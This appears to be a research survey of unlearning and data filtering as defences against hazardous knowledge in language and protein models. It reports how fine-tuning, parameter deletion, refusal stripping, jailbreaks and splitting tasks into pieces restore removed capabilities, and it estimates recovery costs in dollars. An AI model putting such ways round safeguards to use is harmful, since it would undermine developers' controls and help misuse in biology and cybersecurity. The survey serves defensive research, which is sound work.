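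Developers in practice have no ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues next used models unlearned with GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU as teachers and trained a new student to imitate each one. The students relearned the forget domain more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. RMU did less well on arithmetic. After unlearning, its teacher solved 62% of addition and subtraction problems and 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. A student can inherit both the damage to the skills that were meant to be kept and any capability the teacher failed to suppress.

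The drawback is that training a fresh student takes about as many steps as pretraining did. But the method needs far fewer labels than filtering, which has to classify all the pretraining data. The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of that data, and distillation needed none.

To reduce the cost, the team developed UNDO, which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

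θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise of the kind used to start a new model, α sets how much of the old model to remove, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a parameter of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus a small random number. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher α made the removal more durable but lengthened the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched perfect data filtering in resistance to relearning and used 60% to 80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch.

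The largest test used the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B and WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning, but at a mild setting (α = 0.25) it also lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. At stronger settings, the MMLU score after repair fell from the original model's 55% to 37% (α = 0.35) and 25% (α = 0.6), the level expected from guessing. On this test, UNDO's trade-off between removal and retained ability was about the same as that of other methods.

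Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of repair. They could train on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the text used to pretrain Gemma, while repairing the smaller models with α = 0.6 had taken 20% to 35% of their pretraining text. At 35%, repairing Gemma would take 700 billion tokens. A company that already plans to distill a model could add an unlearning step at little extra cost, but nobody has shown that the results on Korean and arithmetic hold for hazardous knowledge in a large model.

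### Targeting the minor components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why fine-tuning so easily reverses most unlearning. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget text and calculated the principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these components, and later fine-tuning on forget text often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along the minor components.

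Using a simplified, linear model of training, Xiao and colleagues estimate the share of the change that fine-tuning reverses as

1 − exp(−k · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and k is a constant. If kσ² is 0.5 for a dominant component, ten steps reverse 99% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of that variance, ten steps reverse 5%.

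Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant part of each activation before calculating the forget term:

P(h) = h − Σ (h · v_k) v_k

Each v_k is a direction to exclude. The forget term can then use an existing method such as RMU, but training mostly pushes along the minor components.

Adding MCU to RMU alone made little difference. After unlearning with RMU and retraining on part of the forget set, the model scored 54.6% on held-out cybersecurity questions, and 53.9% when unlearning also used MCU. The original model scored 57.6%. MCU helped more in combination with CIR, an earlier technique that removes the dominant components from the gradient. After retraining, the model scored 50.5% with RMU and CIR, and 43.3% with MCU added. The best combination replaced RMU with a method that turns the outputs of the MLP blocks away from their original direction, which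 lowered the score to 31.6%.

CIR also prevented most of the side effects. RMU alone lowered the MMLU score from 65.1% to 52.8%, but with CIR the score was 64.1%. MCU added no such benefit, and combining it with CIR made the initial removal slightly weaker, raising the score on the removed capability before retraining by 4 to 6 points. A developer would have to weigh this weaker removal against the slower recovery.

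### Specifying only what to keep

All these methods need a forget set, and a developer may not be able to list everything a model should forget. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, specify only the retain set and remove everything else. Their model generates random text of its own, which serves as a sample of what it knows, and the program minimises

λ · average of log p(x) over generated text + (1 − λ) · loss on the retain set

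The first term is lowest when the model gives every token the same probability. Minimizing it has the same effect as MaxEnt, but on everything the model might write. The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the material to keep.

The team preserved the models' medical ability in one set of experiments and their mathematical ability in another, using models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They also added a rule that replaces a model's output with a fixed refusal whenever the model's probabilities are close to uniform. In the medical experiments, jailbreaks succeeded on Llama-3.2-1B about half of the time before unlearning and at most 0.3% of the time afterwards. Its average score on medical questions fell only from 36.7% to 36.1%. After unlearning based on 40,000 harmful examples, jailbreaks still succeeded 21% to 23% of the time, even with the same refusal rule. Fine-tuning on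 medical data alone made some models less safe. For Llama-3.2-3B, it raised the success rate on one set of jailbreaks from 18% to 60%.

Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method only for specialised models, such as an assistant for doctors, because a general-purpose chatbot has no short list of abilities to keep. The method also can't separate a dangerous capability from a useful one if both fall within the retain set. A model that keeps its medical knowledge may also keep much of the virology that other developers are trying to remove. The team tested the method with general harmful requests, which provide little evidence about this overlap.

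## What it costs to bring a removed capability back

Fine-tuning can teach a model almost any subject, so an unlearned model that regains its knowledge of virology after a few hundred steps may have kept it all along or relearned it from the new text. To tell which, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tune the model on some of the facts it should have lost, then ask about others that can't be inferred from the first group.

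### Telling hidden facts from missing ones

Suppose a developer makes a model forget the years of 785 events in the 20th century. A tester then reteaches it the years of 628 of those events and asks about the other 157. Knowing when the World Health Organization was founded doesn't help the model work out when an unrelated battle took place, so if it now gets the battle's year right, that year must still have been in its parameters.

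Deeb and Roger define complete removal as

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer to a question, θ stands for the original parameters and U(θ) for the parameters after unlearning. I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the parameters after perfect unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so the test uses accuracy on the withheld facts as an estimate.

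They tested Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the withheld facts after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This slightly overstates the recovery because guessing gives 25% accuracy. If the original model got 68% right, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 60%, or 81% of the original model's margin above chance.

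Fine-tuning still recovered the withheld dates when Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning method RMU so heavily that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%. To check whether the fine-tuning itself was teaching the withheld facts, they also trained a model on invented birthdays it had never seen. It scored at most 31.2% on the invented birthdays they had held back, so the fine-tuning teaches very little about the withheld facts.

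The results differed when the researchers had taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning before making it forget them. RMU still left most of the birthdays recoverable, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%. In benchmarks such as TOFU, models are also taught invented facts before unlearning them, so these benchmarks may overstate how durable unlearning is for knowledge from pretraining.

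A high score on the withheld facts shows that the model still had them, but a low score doesn't prove they are gone. The facts could be hidden in different parts of the network, and relearning some would then not uncover the rest. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another. Deeb and Roger give programming as an example of a capability that is hard to divide into such facts.

### Sixteen steps or fewer

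Around the same time, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that the training text doesn't have to include the removed subject. RMU had lowered the WMDP-Bio score of a public 7-billion-parameter model from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on ten general biology examples that didn't overlap with the forget set raised the score to 61.6%. The score of a model treated with NPO rose from 29.5% to 52.7%.

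In the same test, the score of a model that had only been trained to refuse questions on the subject rose from 27.9% to 57.0%. By this measure, RMU was no harder to undo than refusal training. The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that people now routinely strip the refusals from open-weight models.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried five ways of changing the prompt and six of changing the activations or parameters. The table shows the best version of each unlearned model. The first three results columns are WMDP-Bio scores in per cent. MT-Bench rates long written answers out of 10.

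| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best change to the model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU+LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise (adds noise to harmful representations) | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
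| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PB&J (a projection method) | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

Every fine-tuning run used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only TAR mostly resisted the fine-tuning, but this resistance has little value because the TAR model could barely write a coherent answer.

Prompts alone recovered far less, which makes them a poor test of removal. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) rephrased WMDP-Bio questions for models treated with eight methods. One change to the prompt raised an ELM model's accuracy from around 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. No other method failed as badly, and the paper describes RMU as robust removal. The fine-tuning results contradict that conclusion, because ten general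 biology texts had restored nearly everything in an RMU model.

Even for a closed model, whose users can only send prompts, developers can run fine-tuning attacks before release to get a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. AISI also contributed attacks that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as those on 60 of the 65.

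### Why suppressed skills return quickly

A common explanation is that fine-tuning changes how a model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Pretraining builds up knowledge over billions of tokens, whereas unlearning runs for perhaps a few hundred steps. The easiest way to meet the unlearning objective in that time is to block the model's access to a whole subject without erasing the individual facts, so later fine-tuning only has to remove the block.

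This would explain why relearning some facts brings back others. If unlearning had erased each fact separately, training on 628 dates would not bring back the other 157. It also fits two experiments in which Łucki and colleagues recovered knowledge without further training. Cancelling the shift RMU had caused in the activations raised the WMDP-Bio score to 64.7%, slightly above the original. Deleting 0.9% of the parameters raised it to 54.0%. Deleting parameters can't teach a model biology, so the knowledge must have been in the remaining parameters.

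The wrapper can also hide knowledge from researchers who look inside the model. The same team tried to read answers from the RMU model's intermediate layers and got only 31.8% right. A developer could easily mistake this result for evidence that the knowledge had been removed.

This account also fits the birthday results. Deeb and Roger suspect that learning facts in fine-tuning also changes a model only superficially, so more fine-tuning can reverse it. A filtered model, by contrast, has no hidden facts to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models gained nothing from training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had been enough to undo circuit breaking.

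Xiao and colleagues offer a more detailed version of this explanation. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, which many texts on a subject share, so training on almost any of those texts can restore them. The minor components carry details of particular texts. When a batch contains many different texts, the training signals along these minor components tend to cancel out, so they are hard to restore without the original material.

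### A defence that does better

Xiao and colleagues evaluated their 2026 method, MCU, with Deeb and Roger's test. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.0% on biology. After it was unlearned with a method that breaks up the outputs of the MLP blocks and then retrained to relearn, it scored 58.8% on the withheld questions. Adding CIR, the earlier technique that filters the gradient, lowered this to 29.7%, and adding MCU as well lowered it to 26.4%, barely above chance. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.5%.

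This result is much better than any in the 2024 tests, although most of the improvement on biology came from CIR. MCU is also sensitive to how many components it excludes. With two excluded, the biology score after relearning was 36.7%, while settings from 4 to 32 gave scores between 24% and 26%.

In the test, the attacker gets only facts that the model is not later asked about. Someone with papers on the removed subject could teach the model the tested facts directly, and Xiao and colleagues' results give little indication of how much text that would take. The researchers also leave jailbreaks to future work.

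In a survey of work up to mid-2026, Shankar and colleagues distinguish between suppressing a model's answers, weakening its internal representation of a subject, and true forgetting, which would make the model equivalent to one trained without the data to be forgotten. None of the methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting, which they consider the minimum standard for hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger are less strict, saying that safety may only require making knowledge hard enough to access, in which case the important question is how much effort it takes to recover the knowledge.

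### Filtering viruses out of protein models

The most detailed estimate of what it takes to restore a removed capability comes from protein language models. These models are trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids that biologists write as strings of letters. They learn to fill in missing letters, and can then help predict a protein's shape or the effect of a mutation. They are usually open-weight, and their developers have mostly relied on filtering to make them safer.

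In a joint project with Princeton and others, the AI data company Scale reports that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered biological models and that common techniques can recover it. However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody knows how well the genome model Evo 2, examined in another study, would have done without filtering.

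Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, therefore trained filtered and unfiltered models themselves. The models follow the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, and come in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each trained on about 315 billion tokens (one amino acid is one token), drawn from up to 49.5 million protein sequences. Each of the four filters, which they call exclusion tiers, removes everything the narrower ones do.

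| Tier | What the filter removes | Share of sequences removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins of viruses that infect humans | 0.11% |

The team used two narrower tiers, one for pathogens on government control lists and one for influenza A, only for testing. It trained the 3-billion-parameter model without a filter and with tiers 0 and 1. It trained all the smaller models in every version.

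At every size, filtering raised the loss on viral proteins but left the loss on non-viral proteins within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's. As with language models, the gap on the filtered subject, here viral proteins, widened as the models grew.

The team also compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and around 0 for a random one. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the tier-1 model. On non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both. A third test, predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch, showed a smaller loss. At 3 billion parameters, the tier-1 filter lowered precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and raised it slightly on other proteins.

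Removing more data helped, but with sharply diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, tier 0 removed 42 times as many sequences as tier 3 but raised the viral loss only 1.6 times as much (0.161 compared with 0.102).

### Mostly one family of viruses

The average for viral proteins hides large differences. In the largest tier-1 model, a single family, Retroviridae, which includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss. (This counts only families with at least 20 test sequences.)

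In the mutation tests, the filter's effect was also concentrated in retroviruses. It lowered the correlation by an average of 0.342 across six laboratory datasets on retroviruses, compared with 0.124 across all 31 viral datasets. Retroviruses therefore account for slightly more than half of the total drop, and they are the only family for which the team is confident of any drop. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018.

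The unfiltered model was much better at retroviruses than at other viruses. It had learned little about many of the others, so the filters had little to prevent. The same filters might have a larger effect on a better design, since ESM-2 models are weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models, or after longer training. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when the team stopped at 150,000 steps, less than a third of the original ESM-2 schedule.

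When the team removed only some viral families, performance on the others changed little. A developer who filters out a few dangerous families should therefore expect to affect performance on those families, not on viruses in general.

### Under 80 dollars

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences that tier 1 had removed. They counted performance as recovered once a filtered model matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Because they checked at intervals of a few hundred steps or more, each result is a range. The table gives the computation for tier-0 models in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations). The loss figures are for unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria.

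| Parameters | Recovering the loss | Recovering mutation predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

They calculate the computation as

(6N + 12·L·s·d) · D

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, L the number of layers, d their width and s the maximum sequence length. To convert this to money, they assume an H100, a graphics processor common in AI data centres, running at 34% of its peak of 989 trillion operations per second. That is about 1.2 exaFLOPs an hour. The most expensive recovery, at 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, therefore takes 12 to 20 H100-hours. At $4 an hour, it costs $47 to $79 (the team multiplied before rounding the hours).

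Restoring capability on the viruses that matter most for safety may cost even less. The 650-million-parameter models recovered on the listed pathogens after 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs of compute, which cost about $4 to $6. They had recovered on influenza A and the other human viruses by the first check, so the cost was below $2.

Recovery slightly raised the 650-million-parameter models' loss on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026. A recovered model was otherwise nearly indistinguishable from an unfiltered one. After the team trained both on laboratory measurements, their correlations on new viral datasets differed by at most 0.001.

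The filtered 3-billion-parameter model recovered part of its lost performance without viral data. Training it on measurements of non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's starting point. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead.

### What the sums leave out

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two H200 processors for four fine-tuning runs, which is 8.5 processor-hours per run. Maiwald and colleagues round this up to 10 and assume $5 per processor-hour, which gives $50 per run.

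O'Brien and colleagues' longest test cost $50 to run. At best, their filtered models matched the original unfiltered model, but they did not match an unfiltered model that had received the same fine-tuning. Whether $50 buys a full reversal therefore depends on which unfiltered model is the baseline.

Neither estimate includes the cost of finding suitable data. This hardly matters for protein models because most of the sequences are public. For a language model, an attacker without O'Brien and colleagues' collection of papers might spend far more on assembling a similar one than on computing.

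The cost estimates also hold only if the first attempt works. An attacker might need several attempts, would need some skill in machine learning, and would have to find out whether the model's answers were correct. On the other hand, Maiwald and colleagues tested only full fine-tuning, and cheaper methods may exist. Their tests measure skill at predicting viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

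### The methods side by side

The table compares recovery tests by the data and computation they used. For the language models, the computation figures are rough estimates that assume six operations per parameter for each training token. In tests with a fixed budget, the researchers chose in advance how much to train. In the others, the figures are the amounts it took to match an unrestricted model.

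| Restriction and test | Parameters | Data used | ExaFLOPs | Budget and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Łucki and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 general biology texts | under 0.1 | Fixed; WMDP-Bio at 61.6%, against 64.4% originally |
| Three unlearning methods, Deeb and Roger | 8 billion | 628 questions on other facts | under 0.1 | Fixed; at least 88% of accuracy on pretrained facts |
| Seven unlearning methods (all but TAR), Che and colleagues | 8 billion | Up to 128 texts | under 0.1 | Fixed; more than 30 points regained |
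| RMU, Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 13 million biology tokens and as many others (26 million in all) | 0.04 | Until recovery |
| SGTM, Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 92 million biology tokens and as many others (184 million in all) | 0.3 | Until recovery |
| Document filter, Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 100,000 medical tokens | 0.0006 | Until recovery |
| Token removal, Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 230,000 medical tokens | 0.0014 | Until recovery |
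| GRAM, Roland and colleagues | 800 million | Half a million tokens per subject, up to 200 passes | up to 0.5 per subject | Fixed; partial recovery |
| Document filter, O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | 13 | Fixed; still behind an equally fine-tuned baseline |
| Protein filter, Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | 0.8–1.3 billion tokens | 14–24 | Until recovery |

Only results from the same study are safe to compare directly. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter looks thousands of times weaker than O'Brien and colleagues', but Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on medical text in a smaller model, while O'Brien and colleagues asked exam questions about a narrow part of biology. Within studies, methods that keep a model from learning something fairly consistently take several times as much training to undo as RMU does. Rathi and Radford's token removal took 13 times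 as much.

### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered language models needed a smaller fraction of their pretraining tokens to recover the removed capability, but in the protein models the fraction grew with size. Whether filtering remains useful for the largest models depends partly on which trend holds.

Part of the disagreement may come from measuring recovery as a fraction of pretraining. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, whereas every protein model trained on the same 315 billion tokens. If a language model is 30 times larger, trains on 30 times as much text and needs ten times as many tokens to recover the capability, the fraction falls by two thirds even though recovery is harder in absolute terms. With a fixed amount of pretraining text, the same increase in recovery tokens would raise the fraction tenfold.

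Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens, because they learn more from each one. Larger models did improve faster per step, but filtering had also left them with a bigger gap to close, which outweighed the faster improvement. The subjects differ as well. A large language model can probably learn much of medicine from biology and general text, which would reduce the training needed to recover it, whereas the protein models learned little about one viral family from the others.

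The protein trend is also less certain for the largest model than it appears in the table. A 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token as a 650-million-parameter one. If both had needed the same number of tokens to recover the loss, the larger model would have used about 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, well within the measured range of 14 to 24. The number of tokens needed to recover the loss clearly increases between 150 million and 650 million parameters, but any increase beyond that is unclear. For mutation predictions, the same number of tokens would have taken 2.5 to 4.9 exaFLOPs, compared with the 4.8 to 7.1 measured, so the larger model probably did need more tokens. The team trained only one model of each kind, so these differences could be due to chance.

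Even if recovery takes the same number of tokens at every model size, its dollar cost rises with size because each token takes more computation. Maiwald and colleagues think this cost could become a substantial obstacle to recovery in much larger models. If the cost grew in proportion to model size, recovery in a model with 300 billion parameters would cost up to about $8,000, which many individuals could afford. If it grew with the square of model size, recovery would cost about $800,000. The protein results are compatible with a growth rate between these two, but a hundredfold extrapolation from five model sizes is little more than a guess.

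## Knowledge supplied at run time, and capabilities that are not stored facts

Someone can get a filtered model to use a fact it never learned by putting the fact in the prompt or giving the model a search tool to find it. These methods don't change the model's parameters, so a filter's resistance to fine-tuning doesn't prevent them.

To predict the next word of a story during pretraining, a model often has to use something the text stated earlier, such as a character's name or job. It can't have stored those details if the story is new to it, so training rewards a general ability to use information from the text at hand, which is part of what researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt states that an invented protein called harrowin binds to copper, the model can answer a question about what harrowin binds to. Filtering the training data does not impair this ability. The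 filtered *Deep Ignorance* models did at least as well as the unfiltered one on LAMBADA, a test that requires keeping track of a whole passage.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the subject they had filtered out. They took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP forget-domain papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They wanted questions that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a layperson would find hard without it but trivial with it. Each model took the test both closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

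In the open-book test, the unfiltered model and the models that had only been filtered did well. Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking often failed to pick the right answer, even though the abstract contained it. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's activations on forget-domain text, including text the user supplies.

No model resisted fine-tuning followed by the open-book test, probably because fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking and the model can then process the abstract like any other text. None of the defences tested would therefore stop a determined user from getting an open-weight model to work with a hazardous document. Circuit breaking gives more protection when a company keeps the weights private, because users can't remove it.

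O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model probably adds little in such cases, since a person could use the same search tool without it. Their test fits this reply, because the questions were meant to be easy for anyone who had the abstract. But the test doesn't cover a beginner who wouldn't know which of a thousand papers to open, or who would need several combined and explained. The randomised trial of laboratory beginners was too small to settle how much leading models add to an internet search, and it wasn't a study of filtered models.

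For a closed model, the ability to use supplied documents can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter its model and connect it to a database of dual-use documents only for trusted users. A trusted vaccine researcher would get answers based on those documents, while other users would get only the filtered model. The company could withdraw someone's access without retraining the model, but it would have to leave circuit breaking out of the version that reads the database. The open-book test is only weak evidence of how useful such a system would be, because answering one question about one abstract is much easier than helping with research.

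### Working out what is missing

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) argues that a model can rebuild a concept it has lost if it still has the parts, so a prompt doesn't have to contain the answer. In the paper's toy example, a model knows six features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

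If a developer makes a model forget tigers completely, a user can still describe a big, striped cat, give it any name, and ask the model to reason about it. The developer could also remove the concepts that describe a tiger, but permitted animals share all five of its features. Without the concepts of ears, eyes and tails, the model would no longer understand cats, and without size and stripes it would no longer understand zebras. Shumailov and colleagues see the same conflict in a model that should help with school chemistry but not with weapons.

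Their general claim is that for some context c,

M(x) ≈ M′(c + x)

where x is a question on the removed subject, M is the original model and M′ is the model after unlearning. M′ can even be a model that never saw the material, so the argument applies to filtering as well. They conclude that developers also have to screen prompts and answers for as long as the model is in use. They expect this screening to be imperfect, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. Teaching the model that a subject is off limits has its own problems. A user can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, and a refusal may tell a malicious user which recipes are worth pursuing.

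Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, and their tiger example is a favourable one because a tiger is defined by its features. Much of biology, though, has to be measured. A model can't deduce from general principles how a particular virus behaved in a particular experiment. It could suggest possibilities, but someone would have to test them in a laboratory.

Rathi and Radford worry that much larger models could learn a dangerous skill from a few examples supplied by a search tool, but they expect filtering to remain useful. A model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject before answering. A classifier that reads this reasoning would have far more text to examine than a short question provides, which should make jailbreaks harder to hide.

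The same question came up on the forum LessWrong, where Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues also posted their 2026 results on GRAM, the method that puts each restricted subject in a removable module. The answer given there is that GRAM and filtering would still be useful once models can learn continually and re-derive whatever they lack. One reason is that the developer of a closed model can monitor what users put in the prompt and step in before the model gives dangerous instructions. The other is that re-deriving a subject takes computation, since the model might have to read millions of tokens of virology that an unrestricted model learned in training.

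Monitoring prompts or reasoning helps only while the developer runs the model. The need for computation constrains open models too, but how much depends on the task. Rebuilding a whole field might take millions of tokens, while each of O'Brien and colleagues' questions needed one abstract.

The LessWrong answer covers only knowledge in the prompt and leaves out models that keep changing their parameters as they work. Such learning would resemble fine-tuning, so the recovery tests on filtered models give some idea of how fast a model might relearn a filtered subject from new text that covered it. The studies described here show that a filtered model can find an answer in a passage, but none of them tests whether a strong model could re-derive a filtered subject by reasoning, or whether a monitor would notice.

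### When the user supplies everything the model needs

A model should be able to re-derive an answer most easily when the prompt contains everything the answer depends on. This is often the case in computer security. Someone who wants a model to find a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, can give it the program's code. The model then needs few stored facts about that program, but it must be good at reading code and working out how the code might fail.

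Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is very good at finding vulnerabilities in software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving it a project's source code on an isolated system and asking it, in effect, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about.

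They also say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills, and that the skills emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both fixing and exploiting vulnerabilities. The change was abrupt. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the team repeated the experiment.

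Outside evidence supports the claim that models have become better at hacking, though not necessarily the explanation for it. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. In the institute's controlled tests, Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when instructed to and given access. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that some people doubt the model is exceptional, because they argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches it on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. If it does, that would fit the idea that hacking skill comes with general ability, although OpenAI may also have trained for it directly.

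Anthropic's account isn't a controlled experiment. Training a model without a special focus on hacking is different from keeping security text out of its pretraining data, and Carlini and colleagues report no version of the model trained without such text. A filtered version might well be worse at the parts of the work that rely on published techniques. How much worse is an open question, and whether filtering could work in this field depends heavily on the answer.

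### Which capabilities can be isolated

Filtering training data seems to suppress scientific knowledge better than it suppresses propensities such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because scientific facts, such as those about a particular virus, are precise and come from a small part of the training data, while a propensity requires no precise knowledge. To check, they tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts with worked examples could still get around their safeguards.

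This division between precise facts and propensities leaves out finding vulnerabilities, which is neither. Separating facts from skills doesn't fully explain which capabilities are easy to withhold, because some skills are easy to withhold too. For example, a model trained only on English doesn't learn to understand Korean. How easily a capability can be withheld seems to depend on how much of it a model can learn from the rest of its training data.

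The chess experiments by Marosi and Antal illustrate this. Withholding replies to check hurt the models' ability to choose legal replies, because the rule that a player must get out of check applies only in those positions. But even models that had never seen a check ranked the legal replies almost normally, because judging which move is good is much the same in check as in the rest of the game.

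In their formula, τ is the contribution of the rest of the data relative to the skill's own examples, and a perfect filter leaves τ / (1 + τ) of the original odds of success. For legal replies to check, τ fell to 0.014. If τ were 4 for finding vulnerabilities, because the model learned most of the skill from ordinary code and reasoning, a perfect filter would leave 80% of the odds. A model that would otherwise have succeeded half of the time would still succeed 44% of the time. The value of 4 is invented, and the formula may not hold for hacking, but the example shows how a filter could remove every relevant document and still reduce the skill only slightly.

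Roland and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why removal works better in larger models. A small model gets better at virology text mostly by learning how language works in general, which other text can teach. As models grow, more of the improvement comes from material specific to virology, which a filtered model can't get elsewhere. The same reasoning predicts that removal will work poorly for any skill that keeps improving with general ability.

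The experiment with GRAM's cybersecurity module doesn't test this prediction. The module learned from research papers, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted such papers with the module on and off. The rest of the network still learned from ordinary program code, which is probably more useful than papers for finding software flaws. Turning the module off could therefore make the model worse at predicting security papers but leave it nearly as good at breaking into software. Anthropic acknowledges that the evaluations measured text prediction, not performance on real tasks.

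Persuasion and AI research look at least as hard to isolate as hacking, although none of the studies described so far tried to remove either. People argue, advertise, plead and negotiate in almost every kind of text, so persuasion has no special vocabulary that a filter could detect. A developer could filter out the AI research literature, and the model would then know less about particular methods. But much of the work is programming, statistics and experimental design, which the model needs for other jobs too. A user could also supply the missing papers.

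Better filters might help with some of this. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier identifies text containing medical knowledge, whereas an ideal filter would remove whatever text improves the dangerous capability. The two can differ because a passage may teach a model something useful for a task without mentioning the subject. They suggest estimating each passage's influence on the capability and filtering on that basis. For a skill like persuasion, though, a large share of the passages in the corpus might each contribute a little.

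### What legitimate users lose

When a dangerous capability overlaps with a useful one, restricting it also limits people with no harmful purpose. In computer security, for example, defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them, so making a model bad at finding vulnerabilities would take a useful tool from the people who repair software. Anthropic kept this capability in Mythos Preview but restricted who could use it, starting with selected companies and open-source developers so that they could secure important systems first.

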